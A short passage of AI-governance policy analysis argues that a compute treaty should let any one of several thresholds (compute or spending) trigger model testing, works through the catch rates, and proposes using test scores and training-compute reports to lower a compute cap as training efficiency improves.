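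The way a treaty combines these measures makes a large difference to how many dangerous models it catches. Suppose a compute threshold selects 80 per cent of dangerous models and the tests recognise 90 per cent of those selected. If the two errors are independent, the system catches 72 per cent of dangerous models. Requiring a model to exceed a spending threshold as well would lower that figure and give developers another way to avoid testing. Nvidia escaped the 2022 chip controls this way, by reducing one of two measurements. If exceeding either threshold were enough, and the spending threshold selected half of the dangerous models that the compute threshold missed, the two together would select 90 per cent and the system would catch 81 per cent. A treaty should therefore let any one of several measures trigger testing, without requiring the others.

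Tests come too late to enforce a compute cap, but they could help keep it up to date. Epoch AI combines its index with data on training compute to estimate how much progress comes from better software. A treaty body could do the same with reports from every registered run. If a model trained with 10^25 operations matched the score of one that had needed 10^26 two years earlier, training methods would have become about 3.2 times as efficient each year, and the body could lower the cap at the same rate.

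Regular figures of this kind would give a compute treaty something like the scientific assessments used to adjust the Montreal Protocol, although the figures would lag behind the best secret methods.
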